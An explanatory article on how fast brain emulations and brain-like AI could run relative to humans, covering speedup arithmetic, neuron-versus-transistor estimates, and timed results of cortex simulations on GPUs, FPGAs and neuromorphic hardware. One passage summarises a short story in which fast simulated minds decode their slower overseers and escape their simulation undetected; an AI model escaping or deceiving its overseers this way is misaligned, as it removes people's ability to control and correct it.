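# Speed advantages of digital minds: brain-like AI running faster than real time

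## What does it mean for a mind to run faster than real time?

A digital mind is a mind that runs on a computer, such as a software copy of one person's brain or an artificial intelligence (AI) that resembles the brain loosely or hardly at all. The cells of a biological brain keep its speed within narrow limits, whereas a program runs as fast as its hardware allows. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on AI beyond the human level, notes that people can speed up a digital computer, slow it down or halt it for any length of time, which gives AI a wider range of timescales than humans have. If a computer ran a human-like mind at a thousand times the brain's speed, that mind would do a thousand hours of thinking in one hour of real time.

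### What the computer would run

The brain sends signals through cells called neurons. A neuron receives signals from other neurons, and when their combined effect crosses a threshold, it fires a spike, a pulse of voltage that lasts about a thousandth of a second. The spike travels along the neuron's output fibre to its synapses, the junctions where it passes signals to other neurons. Each synapse makes the receiving neuron slightly more or less likely to fire, and much of learning consists of changes in the strength of this effect. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), the philosopher Nick Bostrom estimated that the human brain has about 100 billion neurons with about 5,000 synapses each, carrying signals about 100 times a second on average. He thought most of these figures were more likely too high than too low.

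A computer model of this machinery stores numbers for the state of every neuron and the strength of every synapse. It calculates how those numbers change over a short slice of simulated time, called a time step, stores the new values, and repeats. With a time step of 0.1 millisecond, a common choice, one simulated second takes 10,000 steps. A computer that computes 10,000 steps per second of real time therefore runs the model at the brain's speed, and one that computes ten million runs it 1,000 times as fast. As long as the model has no contact with the outside world, its speed doesn't change what happens inside it, so the same spikes occur in the same order.

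Whether such a model amounts to a copy of a mind depends on what it reproduces. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes simulation from emulation, as did a 2008 roadmap by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom. A simulation gives the same outputs as the original for the same inputs, but it may use a different internal process. An emulation gives the same outputs because it carries out the same internal causal process, at some chosen level of biological detail.

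Their example is a language model, a program that learns to predict text, trained on a person's diary. The program could imitate the diarist's style and opinions convincingly. But if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would most likely make one up, because a diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the brain behind it. An emulation of that brain would find the memory or report that there was none. Running the diary program a thousand times faster would only produce imitation diary text more quickly, while speeding up the emulation would give the diarist more time to think.

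That definition depends on the "chosen level of biological detail", and nobody yet knows which details a faithful copy needs. Neurons and synapses may be enough, or hormones, non-neuronal cells and individual proteins may matter too. Zanichelli and colleagues propose a "minimal brain emulation", a baseline below which a model counts only as a simulation, and they call a model "whole brain" only if it includes at least 90% of the neurons in the original. A model could meet both criteria and still be a poor copy, because Zanichelli and colleagues measure faithfulness separately. For mice and humans, comprehensive emulation remains at the proof-of-concept stage.

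Brain-like AI, meaning AI that engineers build on the brain's design principles, need not copy any particular brain. Bostrom's 1998 paper describes one route, in which engineers work out the brain's learning rules (perhaps as few as two or three), give an artificial network a suitable starting structure, and feed it a rich stream of sights and sounds so that it learns much as a child does. An emulation's speed can be measured against the brain it copies, but the speed of a mind with no biological original can only be measured against how fast people do the same work, and the answer may well differ between, say, arithmetic and conversation.

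### Subjective time and wall-clock time

Wall-clock time is time as an ordinary clock measures it in the outside world. Subjective time is time as the running mind would count it. The speedup connects them:

speedup = subjective time ÷ wall-clock time

A mind with a speedup of 1,000× lives through 1,000 subjective hours in one wall-clock hour. Neuroscientists who run brain models usually report the inverse, the real-time factor, which is wall-clock time divided by simulated time. A model that needs ten seconds to compute one second of brain activity has a real-time factor of 10 and a speedup of 0.1, so a lower real-time factor means a faster simulation.

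| Speedup | Subjective time in one wall-clock hour | In one day | In one year | Wall-clock time for one subjective year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10× | 10 hours | 10 days | 10 years | 36.5 days |
| 1,000× | 42 days | 2.7 years | 1,000 years | 8.8 hours |
| 10,000× | 1.1 years | 27 years | 10,000 years | 53 minutes |
| 1,000,000× | 114 years | 2,700 years | 1 million years | 31.5 seconds |

These conversions don't show whether any machine could reach the speeds in the lower rows. Even much smaller speedups would be useful. Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, points out that a mind only 10% faster than its rivals gains more than an extra month of thinking every year.

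The best-known description of life in the lower rows comes from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), in a passage that the blogger Milan reproduces in *On the potential of superfast minds*. Bostrom writes that at 10,000×, an emulation could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times normal speed, it could do a millennium of intellectual work in one working day. This is roughly right, since eight hours at that speed comes to about 900 years if the mind never rests. Bostrom also imagines the fast mind watching a friend's dropped teacup fall for several hours, which is a little too long. A cup takes about 0.45 seconds to fall one metre, or an hour and a quarter at 10,000×.

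The teacup scene depends on a difference in speed between the mind and its surroundings. *Pigs in Cyberspace* (Moravec, 1992) calls the effect of computational speedups on the inhabitants of a simulated world paradoxical because, at first glance, they would feel nothing. *Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter, 2012) explains that if a computer uniformly speeds up a whole virtual world, including its inhabitants, they cannot detect the change because everything keeps its usual pace relative to everything else. They would notice it only if they could observe the physical world, where events would appear to slow down.

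Hutter writes that if a mind speeds up but its environment does not, the mind can think longer about each observation but receives fewer observations per subjective hour. A chess player with a thousand times longer to consider each move would probably play better, but a gardener sped up by the same factor would mostly be waiting for seedlings to grow. A mind's speedup therefore doesn't determine how much faster its projects progress.

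The word "subjective" can also mislead, because it does not settle whether a digital mind would feel anything. Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, accepts that some people will doubt that a brain model has any inner experience, but replies that the model must at least act as if it does, because it acts like the original. That behavior is enough for counting hours of work, so the number in the table is the same whether or not anyone experiences those hours, although the question matters a great deal for ethics.

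### Faster, more numerous, better

Three advantages of digital minds are often conflated: thinking faster, existing in many copies, and thinking better. Bostrom's 2014 book separates them as forms of superintelligence, meaning intellects that greatly outperform humans in practically every field. *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (Trazzi and Yampolskiy, 2018) quotes the definitions. A speed superintelligence "can do all that a human intellect can do, but much faster". A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that together vastly outperform any existing cognitive system across many general domains. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter.

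Speed, quality of intelligence and the number of minds can each increase without the others. Trazzi and Yampolskiy, who want to make AI safer by limiting it, warn that an AI whose hardware holds it to human speed could still be qualitatively superintelligent. Hutter observes that humans are more intelligent than dogs, not merely faster. A dog thinking 1,000 times faster would still not learn algebra. Hutter also notes that if all extra computing power goes into adding minds to a virtual world, no individual in it thinks any faster, although the larger society may produce more inventions per year.

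Speeding up one mind and adding more minds can differ in their effects on latency and throughput. Latency is the delay before a single result arrives, and throughput is the total work done per unit of wall-clock time. Grace (2014), *Superintelligence 5*, a reading guide to Bostrom's book, uses the example of finding a fact on the internet. Adding numbers to that example, if there are ten facts to look up and an ordinary person needs ten minutes for each, ten ordinary people with one question apiece finish in ten minutes. One person running at 10× speed also finishes all ten in ten minutes, so the throughput is the same. But the fast person has the first answer after one minute, nine minutes before the group has any.

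Now suppose that each question depends on the answer to the one before. The fast person still needs ten minutes, but the group needs a hundred, because at any moment nine of its members have nothing to work on. Work whose steps must follow one another is serial, and work that people can divide up and do at the same time is parallel. Extra copies help with parallel work, while extra speed helps with both kinds, provided the time is spent thinking and not waiting for a web page to load. Bostrom's 1998 paper gives the scientific community as an example of a collective with enormous throughput but very high latency, since nobody can hold a real-time conversation with it.

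Sotala's survey shows how small a part of the whole list speed is. It sorts the possible advantages of digital minds into four groups:

- Hardware: greater serial speed, and greater parallel power and memory.
- Self-improvement: better algorithms, new mental modules for particular kinds of problem, and changes to the mind's own motivation.
- Co-operation: copying, closer teamwork, better communication and the transfer of skills from one mind to another.
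- Freedom from human handicaps, such as faulty rules of thumb and socially motivated reasoning.

Of these, only greater serial speed directly gives a mind more subjective time per hour. Better algorithms could have the same effect if they let the same thoughts run in fewer steps. Copying instead saves the time needed to raise and train a mind. Sotala notes that a person needs two or three decades between birth and productive work, while someone with the necessary hardware could copy a digital mind, including its skills, very quickly.

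Sotala also warns against inferring a mind's speed from a computer's total power. Recent growth in computing power has come increasingly from adding processors that work in parallel. A future machine with far more power than a brain might therefore run a mind only modestly faster and use the remaining power for something like a larger working memory, which would let the mind follow more trains of thought at once and weigh more considerations before deciding.

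Current work still blurs speed with other advantages. Genewein and colleagues list "internal processing speed" separately from "lossless replication", their term for copying a program together with everything it has learned. But they count both faster sequential computation and more parallel computation as processing speed, and only the sequential kind is sure to bring the next thought sooner. Their informal standard for artificial superintelligence is a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years, and that needs perhaps a tenth of the time or less. This standard combines all three advantages, so a system could meet it through greater intelligence or large numbers as well as through a high speedup.

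### A short history of the idea

Hutter traces the "speed explosion," an early argument about machines that improve machines, to Ray Solomonoff in 1985 and Eliezer Yudkowsky in 1996. Suppose computing speed doubles after every two years of research, and the researchers are programs running on the latest computers. The first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, then six months, and so on, so the series adds up to only four years. Sotala points out that somebody still has to build each generation of computers, and factories do not speed up just because the designers do.

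In 1994, the economist Hanson asked what daily life would be like for uploads, people whose brains had been copied into software. He compared uploading to porting a program to a new type of machine, which requires understanding the program's language but not how the program works. To a fast upload, computers would seem sluggish and communication delays would make the Earth feel bigger. An upload who wanted a body to match its speed might choose one about 7 millimetres tall that moved about 260 times faster than a human body, and might live under an artificial sun that rose and set 260 times a day. Hanson still thought the most dramatic consequences would come from copying uploads.

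Yudkowsky's short story *That Alien Message* (2008) is told from the perspective of the faster minds. Humanity discovers that it lives inside a simulation run by much slower beings, who send it pictures one frame at a time, with ten years between frames. Humans decode the frames, learn the senders' physics and psychology, and break out before the senders suspect anything. The escape takes three alien days and half a billion human years, a speedup of about 60 billion. The story is limited as an argument about speed alone, because Yudkowsky gives its humans an average IQ of 140, lets them co-operate for geological ages, and says outright that they are smarter than the aliens as well as faster. Its stated moral is about how much a good reasoner can learn from very little data.

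Bostrom's 2014 book then introduced the terms speed, collective and quality that most later writers use. *The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016) returned to the 1994 scenario at book length. An "em" is Hanson's word for a working emulation of a particular human. A kilo-em runs at 1,000 times human speed and a milli-em at one-thousandth of it. In Hanson's scenario the typical worker is a kilo-em, partly because the cost of running an em rises roughly in proportion to its speed. Ems usually run faster for leisure than for work. Hanson assumes that engineers can emulate brains, copy them and run them at different speeds, and spends the book working out how a society of ems would behave.

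## Why do some authors expect speedups of a thousand or a million?

Hanson's kilo-ems and Bostrom's million-fold minds are both based on comparing the parts of a brain with the parts of a computer. Neurons fire and nerve fibres carry signals slowly, while a computer's transistors (the tiny switches in a chip) and wires do the equivalent jobs far faster. A machine that went through the same steps as a brain, but with faster parts, would finish each thought sooner. Few people dispute the speeds of the parts, but there is disagreement about how to work out the speed of a whole mind from them, and estimates of the speedup range from about 100× to ten million×.

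### Neurons and transistors

In a passage that the research group AI Impacts reproduces in *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*, Bostrom compares the firing rate of neurons with the clock speed of a microprocessor. (The clock is a regular signal that keeps a chip's circuits in step.) Neurons peak at about 200 spikes a second, while a modern microprocessor runs at about 2 gigahertz, or two billion clock cycles a second, which is ten million times faster. The AI safety researcher Andrew Critch uses the same figure in *Slow motion videos as AI risk intuition pumps*, where he asks readers to imagine AI systems making decisions ten million times faster than people. A commenter there reconstructs the figure by dividing 1 gigahertz by 100 spikes a second.

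In laboratory tests, some neurons fire faster than Bostrom's figure of 200 spikes a second. In *Firing Frequency Maxima of Fast-Spiking Neurons in Human, Monkey, and Mouse Neocortex*, Wang, Ke and colleagues (2016) tested 92 fast-spiking neurons, which inhibit neighbouring cells, in brain tissue that surgeons had removed from 24 patients, most of them with epilepsy. They stimulated each neuron with increasingly strong half-second pulses of current until its spikes began to collapse. The maximum rate averaged 338 spikes a second, and the fastest neuron reached about 640. These rates were forced in slices of tissue, and ordinary firing is much slower. Still, replacing 200 with 338 only lowers the ratio from ten million to about six million.

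A more important issue is that firing rate may be the wrong thing to compare with a computer's clock speed. A neuron that fires once a second may still need to fire at the right millisecond. For this reason, *Neuroenergetics and the kinetic design of excitatory synapses* (2005), a review of how energy supply limits the brain's pace, puts the brain's "clock speed" at about 1,000 cycles a second. Computers of the time ran at 3 gigahertz, three million times faster. The commenter on Critch's essay guesses that recording each spike to the nearest 10 milliseconds would usually be good enough, give or take a factor of ten, but notes that the brain locates sounds using timing differences of a few microseconds. If a digital copy of the brain had to keep time to 5 microseconds everywhere, a 2-gigahertz clock would be only 10,000 times faster than the brain's. Probably only a few circuits need such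 precision, but nobody yet knows which.

### How many steps make a thought?

The comparison also depends on serial depth, the number of steps that must follow one another before a result is ready. Because neurons are slow, the brain can't fit many steps into a quick thought. Bostrom estimates that anything the brain does in under a second uses at most about a hundred steps in a row, and perhaps only a few dozen. *Neural Networks, Artificial Intelligence and the Computational Brain* (2021) gives about ten steps for visual perception, which takes less than a tenth of a second. The brain can do so much in so few steps because billions of neurons work at each one.

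Sandberg (2018), in *There is plenty of time at the bottom*, explains that a task's longest chain of dependent steps, which he calls the critical path, sets a minimum time for the task however much hardware is available. For example, one processor adding up 1,024 numbers needs 1,023 additions, one after another. With enough processors, a computer can add the numbers in pairs, then add the 512 results in pairs, and so on, finishing in ten rounds. Extra processors can't reduce the number of rounds any further. Some problems, such as tracing the orbits of three bodies that pull on one another, consist almost entirely of critical path.

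A brain is closer to the adding-up case. Suppose a thought takes 100 steps of 10 milliseconds each, or one second in total. If a machine had enough hardware to do all the work of a step at once, and each step took a microsecond, it would finish the same thought in a tenth of a millisecond. That is 10,000 times faster, without any improvement in how the mind thinks.

The weak point is the word "step". A University of Hong Kong philosophy page discusses the hundred-step argument in its older role, as an objection to AI programs that need long chains of instructions, and replies that the count depends on what one calls a step. Pressing "print" is one step for the person at the keyboard and a great many for the computer. In the same way, what a neuron does in one go might take a digital circuit thousands of operations in a row. A usable estimate has to include that number:

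speedup = machine steps per second ÷ (brain steps per second × machine steps in a row for each brain step)

### Different allowances, different speedups

Critch's figure in effect sets the last term to one. Two better-known estimates use much larger values. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), allows 1,000 transistor operations in a row for each spike. Hanson allows 10,000 circuit cycles in *Scales*, a chapter of *The Age of Em*.

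| Estimate | Brain steps per second | Machine steps per second | Machine steps in a row per brain step | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critch | 100 | 1 billion | 1 | 10 million |
| *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* supplement | 100 | 1 billion | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Hanson | 50 | about 670 billion | 10,000 | about 1 million |

Yudkowsky and Soares reach their figure of a thousand by adding detail to an overly simple model of the brain. In the simple model, every neuron is either firing or silent, transistors store the current pattern, and fixed circuits work out the next one. This device would run at the speed of its transistors, but they doubt that it could do a brain's work, because real spikes build up and fade at different rates. It also couldn't learn, since its rules would be fixed in the wiring. They then suppose that hundreds of transistors represent one neuron's state, and that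 a spike's strength changes through 999 interactions along its route, each depending on the one before. A thousand transistor flips in a row take a microsecond, whereas a neuron firing 100 times a second takes 10 milliseconds per spike.

They offer this as an illustration, not a forecast of what a detailed simulation of a neuron would need. It covers only what a spike carries and omits the calculation that determines whether a neuron fires. They report no scientific consensus on that calculation, but say they would be surprised if the shortest possible chain were much longer than a thousand flips. The 10,000× figure therefore depends on a reasoned guess.

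Hanson's estimate of a million assumes the fastest known circuits, which switch in one and a half trillionths of a second. He compares the time they would take to run 10,000 cycles with 20 milliseconds, which he takes as the least time a real neuron usually needs to react. Ordinary processors are far slower. A 2-gigahertz chip would take 5 microseconds to run the same 10,000 cycles, which reduces the speedup to 4,000×. Hanson adds that energy and cooling must be cheap enough to make the fastest circuits worth using.

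Hanson is also estimating the range of speeds over which an em's cost stays roughly proportional to its speed, which he argues the brain's parallelism makes possible. He puts the top of this range, the "top cheap" speed, at a million times human speed. At the bottom, memory becomes the main cost, because a slow mind needs as much storage as a fast one. Grace (2015), in *Time flies when robots rule the earth*, reports Hanson's middle estimate for that point as one ten-billionth of human speed, with a range from a millionth down to a hundred-trillionth. At the middle estimate, a mind running since the beginning of the universe would have experienced about a year by now.

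Ordinary brain simulation is a stricter test of all three estimates because it usually takes 10,000 time steps per simulated second, compared with the 50 or 100 brain steps in the table. If each time step needed 1,000 cycles in a row on a 1-gigahertz chip, the speedup would be 100×. To reach 10,000×, the chip would have to finish each time step in ten cycles. Some of these time steps may be unnecessary for a faithful copy, but an estimate that counts one step per spike already assumes this.

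### Signals between the parts

Fast switches are of little use if signals travel slowly between them. Nerve fibres carry signals at between 0.5 and 120 metres a second, according to Hanson's chapter, while signals on circuit boards travel at about half the speed of light, or 150 million metres a second. For a machine the size of a brain, this gives a speedup of about a million over the fastest fibres and 300 million over the slowest. A smaller machine could go faster in proportion.

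A larger system has to run slower, because signals take longer to cross it. In the AI Impacts extract, Bostrom estimates that if a message must cross a system and return within 10 milliseconds, the system can be at most about 60 centimetres across with nerve fibres, or roughly the size of a dwarf planet with electronics. But a designer who wants speed has to use the faster signals to shorten delays instead of building a larger system. Sandberg notes that light travels only about a foot in a nanosecond, so the parts of a machine with a one-nanosecond cycle must be within a foot of one another to interact on every cycle.

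In a computer that fills a hall 100 metres long, a signal at half the speed of light takes about 0.7 microseconds to get from one end to the other. A fast nerve fibre carries a signal across a 15-centimetre brain in 1.25 milliseconds. This limits the speedup for end-to-end messages to about 1,900×, however quickly the transistors switch. Signals in slower fibres could be sped up by more, and a good layout would keep neurons that often exchange signals close together. The limit for the whole mind might therefore be higher, but a speedup of a million would still be hard to reach in a building that size.

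### Clock speed and thinking speed

A computer's clock counts the smallest operations it performs, and useful work takes a great many of them. Ege Erdil makes this case in *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, an essay from the time when the H100 was Nvidia's latest AI chip. He works through the delays for a language model on an older Nvidia chip, the A100:

- Reading or writing the nearest on-chip memory takes about 30 clock cycles, and the next level of memory takes 200 to 350.
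- With other overheads, even the smallest matrix multiplication, the basic operation of a neural network, takes about 4.5 microseconds, which is more than 6,000 cycles.
- A multiplication big enough to use the chip efficiently takes about 100 microseconds.
- A typical large model has about 100 layers with at least two multiplications in each, and every layer needs the result of the last, so one pass takes 200 × 100 microseconds, or 20 milliseconds.

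Each pass produces one token, a word or piece of a word, so the model generates about 50 tokens a second. That is not far from human reading speed, even though the chip's clock ticks 1.41 billion times a second.

The same chip can serve many users during those 20 milliseconds, so Erdil concludes that comparing throughput makes more sense. That is fair for estimating how much thinking all the world's computers can do, but speedup depends on latency.

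The gap between a chip's clock speed and the speed at which it can run a neural network is even wider for a network the size of a brain. A commenter on Erdil's essay calculates that an H100 has about 564,000 circuits for multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a total. Bostrom's 1998 figures imply that a human brain has about 500 trillion synapses. If one H100 had to do one such operation for every synapse, each circuit would have to handle nearly 900 million synapses in turn. One pass through them would take half a second, even if the chip could hold all the numbers and never had to wait for any of them. At 100 passes per simulated second, the chip would run the brain at a fiftieth of its natural speed, even though its clock is more than 17 million times faster than a neuron firing 100 times a second.

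A simulator can save work by skipping synapses that carry no signal, and an owner can add more chips. People who accept Erdil's point therefore often argue for a smaller speedup. One commenter on Critch's essay finds ten million implausible but 100× "totally plausible", and thinks the argument about AI risk mostly holds at the lower figure. Another, in the discussion *Good depictions of speed mismatches between advanced AI*, assumes that silicon is ten million times faster than the brain but that engineers are 100,000 times worse at spreading the brain's work across it. This gives 100×, but the 100,000 is only an assumption.

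Another of Critch's commenters suggests speeding up only part of a mind. The fastest reactions need not involve the whole network, so a system could train a small, quick circuit for urgent tasks and run the rest more slowly.

### A circuit for every synapse

The main reply to Erdil, from a commenter who works on AI chips, is that chip designers choose to have connections share circuits to save money, and the brain does without this sharing. In a brain, every synapse is its own piece of hardware, and all of them can work at once. A machine built this way would have a separate multiply-and-add circuit for every connection in the network. For a model with 175 billion connections, that takes about 310,000 times as many such circuits as one H100 contains. The engineer estimates that this machine would run one to two million times faster than the brain, whose parts he puts at 1,000 to 2,000 cycles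 a second.

Another participant objects that such a machine would be too big to run on a single fast clock. With a thousand trillion of these circuits, nearer to what a brain might need, the silicon would cover about two square kilometres. Light takes more than 3 microseconds to cross a kilometre, so a single clock for the whole area could tick no more than about 300,000 times a second. The engineer answers that people would instead build it from thousands of separate chips, each with its own fast clock, which would pass results along optical links. Groups of chips would each handle one layer of the network.

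That answer addresses throughput more than latency. The chips could all work on different inputs at once, but a single thought would still have to pass through them in order. The engineer's own example is a person who reacts to something they see in 300 milliseconds, which leaves room for at most 187 layers of neurons between the eye's signal and the muscle's. A machine doing this a million times faster would have about 300 nanoseconds for 187 layers. At ten cycles a layer, it would need a clock of 6.25 gigahertz, more than three times the H100's. With the H100's clock, the speedup would be about 280,000×, and if the signal had to travel a kilometre, light delay alone would keep it below 90,000×. Those are still enormous speedups, but they assume a machine that nobody has designed in detail.

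Engineers have begun to design chips for individual AI models. *Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Units as General-Purpose Cognitive Substrates* (2025) presents a processor that stores a language model's connection strengths in the layout of its metal wires, and reports 5,555 times the throughput of an H100. That figure doesn't measure how long one user waits for each token. The Canadian startup Taalas has built a single language model into the silicon of its HC1 chip, which produces 17,000 tokens a second for each user, according to heise online's *AI inference cast in silicon*. This is 340 times the rate in Erdil's calculation, so his figure of 20 milliseconds per token depended on the kind of chip and the size of the model. Part of the gain comes from the HC1's model, which has only 8 billion connections. Willison (2026), in *Taalas serves Llama 3.1 8B at 17,000 tokens/second*, also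 quotes the company's description of it as "aggressively quantized", meaning that the chip stores each connection strength very coarsely, in 3 or 6 bits.

Even a large enough version of either chip could not host a brain emulation, because its connection strengths are fixed at the factory and a brain learns by changing them. A fast emulation would need rewritable memory next to every synapse circuit, so that the strengths could change as it runs.

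### The distance from physics to hardware

No known physical law rules out a mind that runs 1,000 or a million times faster than a human one, and in this limited sense the comparison of neurons with transistors succeeds. Sandberg puts the limit for ordinary matter at about a thousand trillion changes of state a second, because faster switching would take more energy than chemical bonds can withstand. Today's computers switch about 100,000 times more slowly than this limit. Yudkowsky and Soares claim little more for the comparison in their supplement, where they use modern transistors as a lower bound on what is physically possible.

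A machine that people could build must also pack enough circuits close together, supply them with data and power, and carry away the heat. Engineers can have fast transistors and still not know how to do all of this in one machine, or whether anyone will manage it. The brain may be slow partly because it uses little energy. *Brain Efficiency*, an essay on how close the brain comes to physical limits, lists energy efficiency and speed efficiency as separate measures, and a design that does well on one can do badly on the other.

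One proposal for the missing design, from 2011, was an artificial cortex made of about 100 trillion memristors, components whose electrical resistance depends on the current that has already passed through them. A memristor can store a connection strength and apply it in the same place, which would remove the traffic between memory and processor and let the machine learn. The author assumed that memristors would cost about as much as the flash memory in a phone, which put the parts for one brain at roughly $200,000. Running at gigahertz speeds, the cortex would think a million times faster than a person. Its long-distance wiring would have to carry around 100 million gigabits a second, a million times the estimated traffic between regions of a human brain, and the author hoped that optical links then under development would be fast enough.

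The plan depended on Hewlett-Packard bringing dense, cheap memristor memory to market in 2013, which the company did not do. Engineers are still working on the idea. *Multi-Level Resistive Synapses for On-Chip Neural Networks* (2026) describes a memristor fabric for a language model with 3 billion connections. The fabric is projected to use less than a seven-hundredth of an H100's power while producing text at a broadly comparable rate. The cortex in the 2011 plan has about 30,000 times as many connections as this model.

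## How fast do brain simulations run on hardware that exists?

Brain models timed on real computers run far slower than a comparison of neurons with transistors suggests. The fastest digital system runs a model of one square millimetre of cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, at 20 times the speed of living tissue. An analogue system runs a much smaller circuit at 10,000 times the speed of living tissue. A model with as many neurons as a human brain has run at least 65 times slower than the brain, and nobody has yet made a working copy of a human mind.

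### One square millimetre of cortex

The standard test uses a model that Tobias Potjans and Markus Diesmann published in 2014. It includes every neuron and synapse beneath one square millimetre of cortical surface, about 77,000 neurons and 300 million synapses. Each neuron follows a simple "leaky integrate-and-fire" rule, in which its single voltage leaks back towards a resting level between incoming spikes and resets after the neuron fires. The model leaves out the neurons' shape and chemistry.

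The model's advantage is that each neuron has about as many connections as it would in a real brain. Earlier models of this circuit used fewer, which left researchers unsure whether the reduction had changed the network's activity. But in 2014 the full model took several minutes to simulate one second of brain activity, and research groups began competing to reduce that time.

Senk, Kurth and colleagues (2025), in *Constructive community race*, compare the results. To qualify, a system has to match the statistics of a reference run, such as how often the neurons fire and how irregularly. The timing starts once the computer has built the network, so it leaves out the set-up. These are some of the main entries:

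| Year | Software or system | Hardware | Real-time factor | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | SpiNNaker | 6 boards of low-power processors | 20 | 0.05× |
| 2018 | NEST | 12 servers | 2.5 | 0.4× |
| 2018 | GeNN | 1 graphics processor (GPU) | 1.8 | 0.5× |
| 2019 | SpiNNaker | 12 boards | 1 | 1× |
| 2021 | GeNN | 1 newer GPU | 0.7 | 1.4× |
| 2022 | NEST | 2 newer servers | 0.53 | 1.9× |
| 2022 | CsNN | 345 reconfigurable chips | 0.25 | 4× |
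| 2023 | GeNN | 1 GPU (RTX 4090) | 0.27 | 3.7× |
| 2023 | neuroAIx | 35 reconfigurable chips | 0.05 | 20× |

SpiNNaker's designers intended it to run in real time with time steps of 1 millisecond. The benchmark needs steps ten times shorter to produce the right activity, so in 2018 the researchers had to run the machine 20 times slower than real time. A year later they reached real time with the same type of chip, twice as many boards and better software. They also had to change the model's starting state, because too many neurons began above their firing threshold, fired together in the first step and overloaded the processors.

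In *Sub-realtime simulation of a neuronal network of natural density*, Kurth, Senk and colleagues (2021) simulated a network of neurons faster than real time on a single conventional server. They wanted this speed in order to study learning and development, which take hours or days in the brain. Senk and colleagues point out that running many simulations in parallel is often no substitute, because researchers need the result of one experiment before they can decide on the next.

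The jump to 20× came from neuroAIx, a cluster of field-programmable gate arrays, which are chips whose circuits can be rearranged after manufacture. Its engineers built dedicated circuits for the neuron calculations, had the cluster fetch synapse data from memory before it was needed, and added long-distance links so that spikes passed through fewer chips. The cluster finishes each 0.1-millisecond step in 5 microseconds, which is less time than NEST, running on ordinary servers, needs just to pass messages between machines.

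Faster systems have also used less energy per synaptic event (one spike crossing one synapse). Energy per event fell about 200-fold from the 12 servers of 2018 to neuroAIx, but it is still at least tens of thousands of times higher than in the brain.

Senk and colleagues doubt that ordinary processors and GPUs will reach even 10× on this model without better algorithms, but they consider 100× plausible for dedicated hardware. The neuroAIx chips are made on a 28-nanometre process, while the RTX 4090 uses a 5-nanometre one, so engineers could gain a lot by moving the design to newer chips. That expectation extrapolates from past trends and depends on communication between the chips keeping up.

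A good benchmark result also doesn't show that a simulator could emulate a particular brain. The test checks only statistics, so a simulator can pass it after replacing all the synapse strengths in a group of neurons with their average. It can also compute each connection from a formula when a spike has to be delivered, instead of storing it. CsNN, the 4× system from 2022, does this, which saves a great deal of memory. But a copy of a particular brain would need that brain's own connections and synapse strengths.

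### Why each further gain is harder

A digital simulation cannot normally start a time step until every processor has finished the previous one and received the spikes it needs. With steps of 0.1 millisecond, a simulation running at the brain's speed has 100 microseconds for each. As the speedup rises, the allowance shrinks:

wall-clock time per step = 100 microseconds ÷ speedup

| Speedup | Time allowed per step | Something that takes about as long |
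|---|---|---|
| 10× | 10 microseconds | Starting four small programs on a GPU |
| 20× | 5 microseconds | Sending a message over an older supercomputer link |
| 100× | 1 microsecond | Sending a message over a recent supercomputer link |
| 1,000× | 0.1 microseconds | Light travelling 30 metres |
| 1,000,000× | 0.1 nanoseconds | A fifth of a clock cycle at 2 gigahertz |

GeNN can't run faster than about 10× real time, even if its calculations take no time at all, because it starts four GPU programs in every step and each start takes at least 2.5 microseconds. Spreading the model over more machines shortens the calculations but adds messages between machines. Senk and colleagues put the delay at 5 microseconds for an older version of InfiniBand, a fast network link common in supercomputers, and 0.5 microseconds for a modern one. *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.07 microseconds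 for one hop on LineShine, a Chinese supercomputer. At 100×, one hop would use up the entire step.

This limit is less strict than it looks, because signals also take time to travel through a real brain. If a spike takes 5 milliseconds to reach a distant region, the simulator has 50 steps to deliver it. At 100× real time, those steps last 50 microseconds, which is plenty for a modern network. The tight deadline applies only to spikes that must arrive within a step or two, and a good layout would keep neurons that exchange such spikes on the same chip.

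CerebroSim, the simulator that Feng and colleagues built for LineShine, takes advantage of this. It sends urgent spikes first and uses spare network capacity for those not due until later. In its human-sized network, messages had an average of 76 steps to arrive, although some had only one. Network delay therefore doesn't rule out speedups well above 100×, at least for long-distance signals. But every chip would still have to finish its part of each step in under a microsecond.

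### Circuits that behave like neurons

BrainScaleS, a system from Heidelberg University, uses analogue circuits as neurons instead of calculating their activity in time steps. In each circuit, a real voltage rises, leaks away and triggers a spike as the neuron equations describe. Electronic components can charge and discharge much faster than a cell membrane, and because all the circuits work at once, a large network runs as fast as a small one. The system typically runs 10,000 times faster than biology, according to *Demonstrating the Advantages of Analog Wafer-Scale Neuromorphic Hardware* (Schmidt, Grübl and colleagues, 2024).

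The main drawback is the small number of circuits. The first-generation system uses a whole silicon wafer, 20 centimetres across, with about 200,000 neuron circuits and 43 million synapse circuits. The benchmark has seven times as many synapses. Its neurons also need so many inputs that several circuits have to act together as one neuron, and the wafer's wiring is limited. Schmidt and colleagues therefore cut the model to 7,712 neurons (a tenth of the original number) and 2.37 million synapses (less than 1%), and strengthened the remaining synapses to compensate. The neurons then fired at rates comparable to those in a software simulation of the reduced network. Senk and colleagues leave this result off their comparison chart because it isn't the full model.

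The group also simulated more than a year of biological time with the reduced circuit in 53 minutes. No conventional computer could do this in a reasonable time. But most of the speed advantage disappeared in short runs. Loading the network took about a minute. After that, each round of changing the inputs, adjusting the synapses and running ten seconds of brain activity took about ten seconds of wall-clock time, even though the activity itself needed only a millisecond. A mind on such hardware would have the same problem if it had to keep stopping for instructions or data from slower machines. When the neurons fired rapidly, the group also recorded only 30 of them, because the links off the wafer couldn't carry all the spikes.

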